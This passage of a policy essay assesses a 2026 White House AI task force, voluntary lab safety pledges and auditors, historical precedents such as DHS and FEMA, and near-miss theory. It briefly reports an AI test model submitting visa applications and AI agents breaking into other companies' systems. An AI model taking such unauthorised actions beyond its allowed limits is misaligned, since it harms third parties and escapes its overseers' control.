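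- biosecurity and other uses of AI that can serve both peaceful and harmful purposes
- control of AI models and accountability for what they do

They also set up committees, according to Reuters' *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews* (2026). Clayton and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, were to run a working group on the September accord. Michael was to build a system for companies to warn the government early about breaches and similar problems.

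*Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) cites a White House account, relayed by Bloomberg, that the meeting did not cover any new laws or rules. The task force's first case concerned an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. Its leaders warned companies that they would not tolerate late notification but announced no penalty.

Officials set deadlines for the accord on December 3, when they met SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. By December 31, 2026, each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By January 31, 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards and will "aim" to have an independent committee of its board review compliance, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post.

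These dates make the accord easier to check, but the pledges remain voluntary. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. A company could hire an auditor on December 31 and meet the hiring deadline before the auditor had examined anything.

Kupor told Curi that audits and direct reports to corporate boards have serious consequences under securities law, which could rival ordinary government oversight. Those consequences may discourage a listed company from misleading its investors, but they offer less protection to people who own no shares, especially if a risk is large for the public but small for the company's profits.

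### The task force against the five requirements

The Super Intelligence Force meets at most one of the five requirements for a standing all-hazards body:

- **Permanence:** It has 120 days to report, and the White House has not committed to keeping it afterwards.
- **Every kind of catastrophe:** It deals with AI. Its study will cover biological threats and infrastructure, but a natural pandemic or a supervolcano is outside its subject.
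- **A mandate in law:** It rests on the president's decision and a charter, and Congress has given it no duties.
- **Its own staff and money:** All four leaders have other jobs, and it is unconfirmed whether the task force has any budget or permanent employees.
- **Some authority over other agencies:** Trump did not say what powers it would have when he announced it, according to The News International's *Trump's Super Intelligence Force* (2026). With cabinet members in the group and a direct line to the president, it can probably get other agencies to cooperate for now.

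A less prominent committee has a firmer legal basis. In December 2025 Congress used the annual defence law to create an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee under the Secretary of Defense. The committee must meet quarterly, assess where AI is heading and report to Congress by January 31, 2027, according to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws. It was created through ordinary lawmaking, seven months before the July disclosures. The group that came out of that crisis has more powerful members but no legal duty to report to Congress.

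Kupor argues against legislation on the grounds that fixed rules would soon be out of date and could have unintended effects. This objection is reasonable for technical limits written into a statute, but it applies less to a permanent office, whose staff could revise their advice as the technology changed. An office would also keep records and experienced people after the 120 days. Kupor suggested that the task force might recommend dividing AI regulation among existing agencies, which would leave no single body responsible for even this one hazard.

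The closest precedent for Trump's White House group is Bush's Office of Homeland Security. Both presidents responded to a crisis by creating a body that needed no vote in Congress. Bush accepted a department eight months later, so a temporary or weak body can be a first step. But in 2002 Lieberman's bill to create the department was gaining support, and the attacks had made opposing it politically risky. So far Trump has faced much less pressure to accept a permanent AI agency.

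### Whether crises produce only single-hazard bodies

The cases support the pattern, but they are a small and selective sample. Anyone who starts with existing offices and looks for a disaster behind each one will usually find it, but will miss the disasters that led to no new office. COVID-19 is stronger evidence, because the same Congress considered an office for pandemics and a committee for all catastrophes within months of each other and created only the office.

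Bodies with a broader remit have often had origins other than a single crisis. FEMA began in 1979 largely because governors complained that they had to deal with too many federal agencies after a disaster. President Carter had proposed the reorganisation in June 1978, nine months before the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. The Administration for Strategic Preparedness and Response came from a December 2006 law on health emergencies of every kind. Congress passed it after several threats, including the anthrax letters of 2001, Hurricane Katrina and a feared outbreak of bird flu, had shown the limits of preparing for only one.

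A broad response therefore seems more likely when a broad proposal exists before the crisis, as Hart and Rudman's did, or when a second disaster of a different kind happens while people still remember the first. Neither condition guarantees a body that would meet the five requirements. Senators approved a detailed text for an interagency committee on catastrophic risk in August 2022, but nobody is promoting it as visibly as Lieberman promoted his department.

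### Extinction and near misses

No one would be left to create an office after an extinction, so for the worst risks Birkland's focusing event has to be a smaller disaster of the same kind or a near miss. Some hazards are likely to produce far more of these events than others.

Suppose a hazard produces an average of *k* visible near misses per catastrophe, in random order. The chance that people see at least one near miss before the first catastrophe is *k* / (*k* + 1), which is about 91% if *k* is ten and 50% if *k* is one. An object the size of the Chelyabinsk asteroid arrives perhaps once in 50 years, and one about 3,000 metres across arrives once in 10 million years. That is around 200,000 small warnings for each global disaster. Nobody knows the ratio for engineered viruses or advanced AI, and the order may not be random if the technology improves quickly.

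A near miss also has to become public to influence policy. In September 1983 a Soviet officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged that a satellite warning of American missiles was false, but most people heard of it only in the 1990s, which was too late. The Cuban missile crisis became public in October 1962, and the American and Soviet governments agreed on a direct communications link the following June. In November 1979 a training program made American warning computers falsely show a large Soviet attack. The military responded by building a separate site for testing software, which was a sensible repair but did not reduce the wider risk of nuclear war.

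People can also draw the wrong lesson from a narrow escape. In *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (2012), Catherine Tinsley, Robin Dillon and Matthew Cronin found that people took fewer precautions when they saw a near miss as a disaster that did not happen, and more when they saw it as a disaster that almost happened. The injuries and broken glass from the Chelyabinsk meteor made it natural to see that event as a disaster that almost happened.

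The AI incidents of 2026 fall between these cases. The agents broke into other companies' systems, so the danger was no longer hypothetical, but the breaches were far from a catastrophe. The White House acted only after the July disclosures were followed by more incidents and warnings from the companies themselves, and as an election approached. Near misses can evidently put a risk on the president's agenda, but these have so far produced only voluntary pledges and a temporary group.

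### What the new Congress could change

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in the midterm elections on November 3, 2026, and take control in January 2027. The founding of DHS shows why this could matter. Lieberman became chair of his committee only because Senator Jim Jeffords left the Republican Party in mid-2001, which gave Democrats the Senate. Had Jeffords stayed, a Republican chair would have decided whether to advance a bill that the White House opposed.

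New committee chairs will choose the hearings and bills. Maria Cantwell, who sponsored the 2024 bill to give the AI Safety Institute a statutory basis, is in line to replace Ted Cruz as chair of the Senate Commerce Committee. Maggie Hassan, who cosponsored the original bill that led to the 2022 Act, is the most senior Democrat after the retiring Gary Peters on the Senate committee that handled it, but it is unconfirmed whether she will become chair. In the House, Rick Larsen could bring back the FEMA bill that Republicans never put to a vote.

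The Senate will also be able to question the task force more easily than it could question Ridge in 2002. Ridge was a presidential adviser, but the task force's four leaders all hold posts that need Senate confirmation. Committees can summon them, ask for documents and delay nominations to their agencies.

Winning the Senate does not let Democrats create an office by themselves, because most bills need 60 votes there to end debate and Trump can veto whatever passes. Democrats also have a reason to wait, because Trump would choose the first director of any office created before January 2029. Congress created the Department of Homeland Security under divided government, but in that case the president eventually wanted the department too.

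The Pentagon's AI committee is due to report to Congress on January 31. The task force's deadline is about 12 days later, when the new chairs will have been in place for little more than a month. If the task force recommends leaving the work to existing agencies, members of Congress who want a permanent office will need their own bill.
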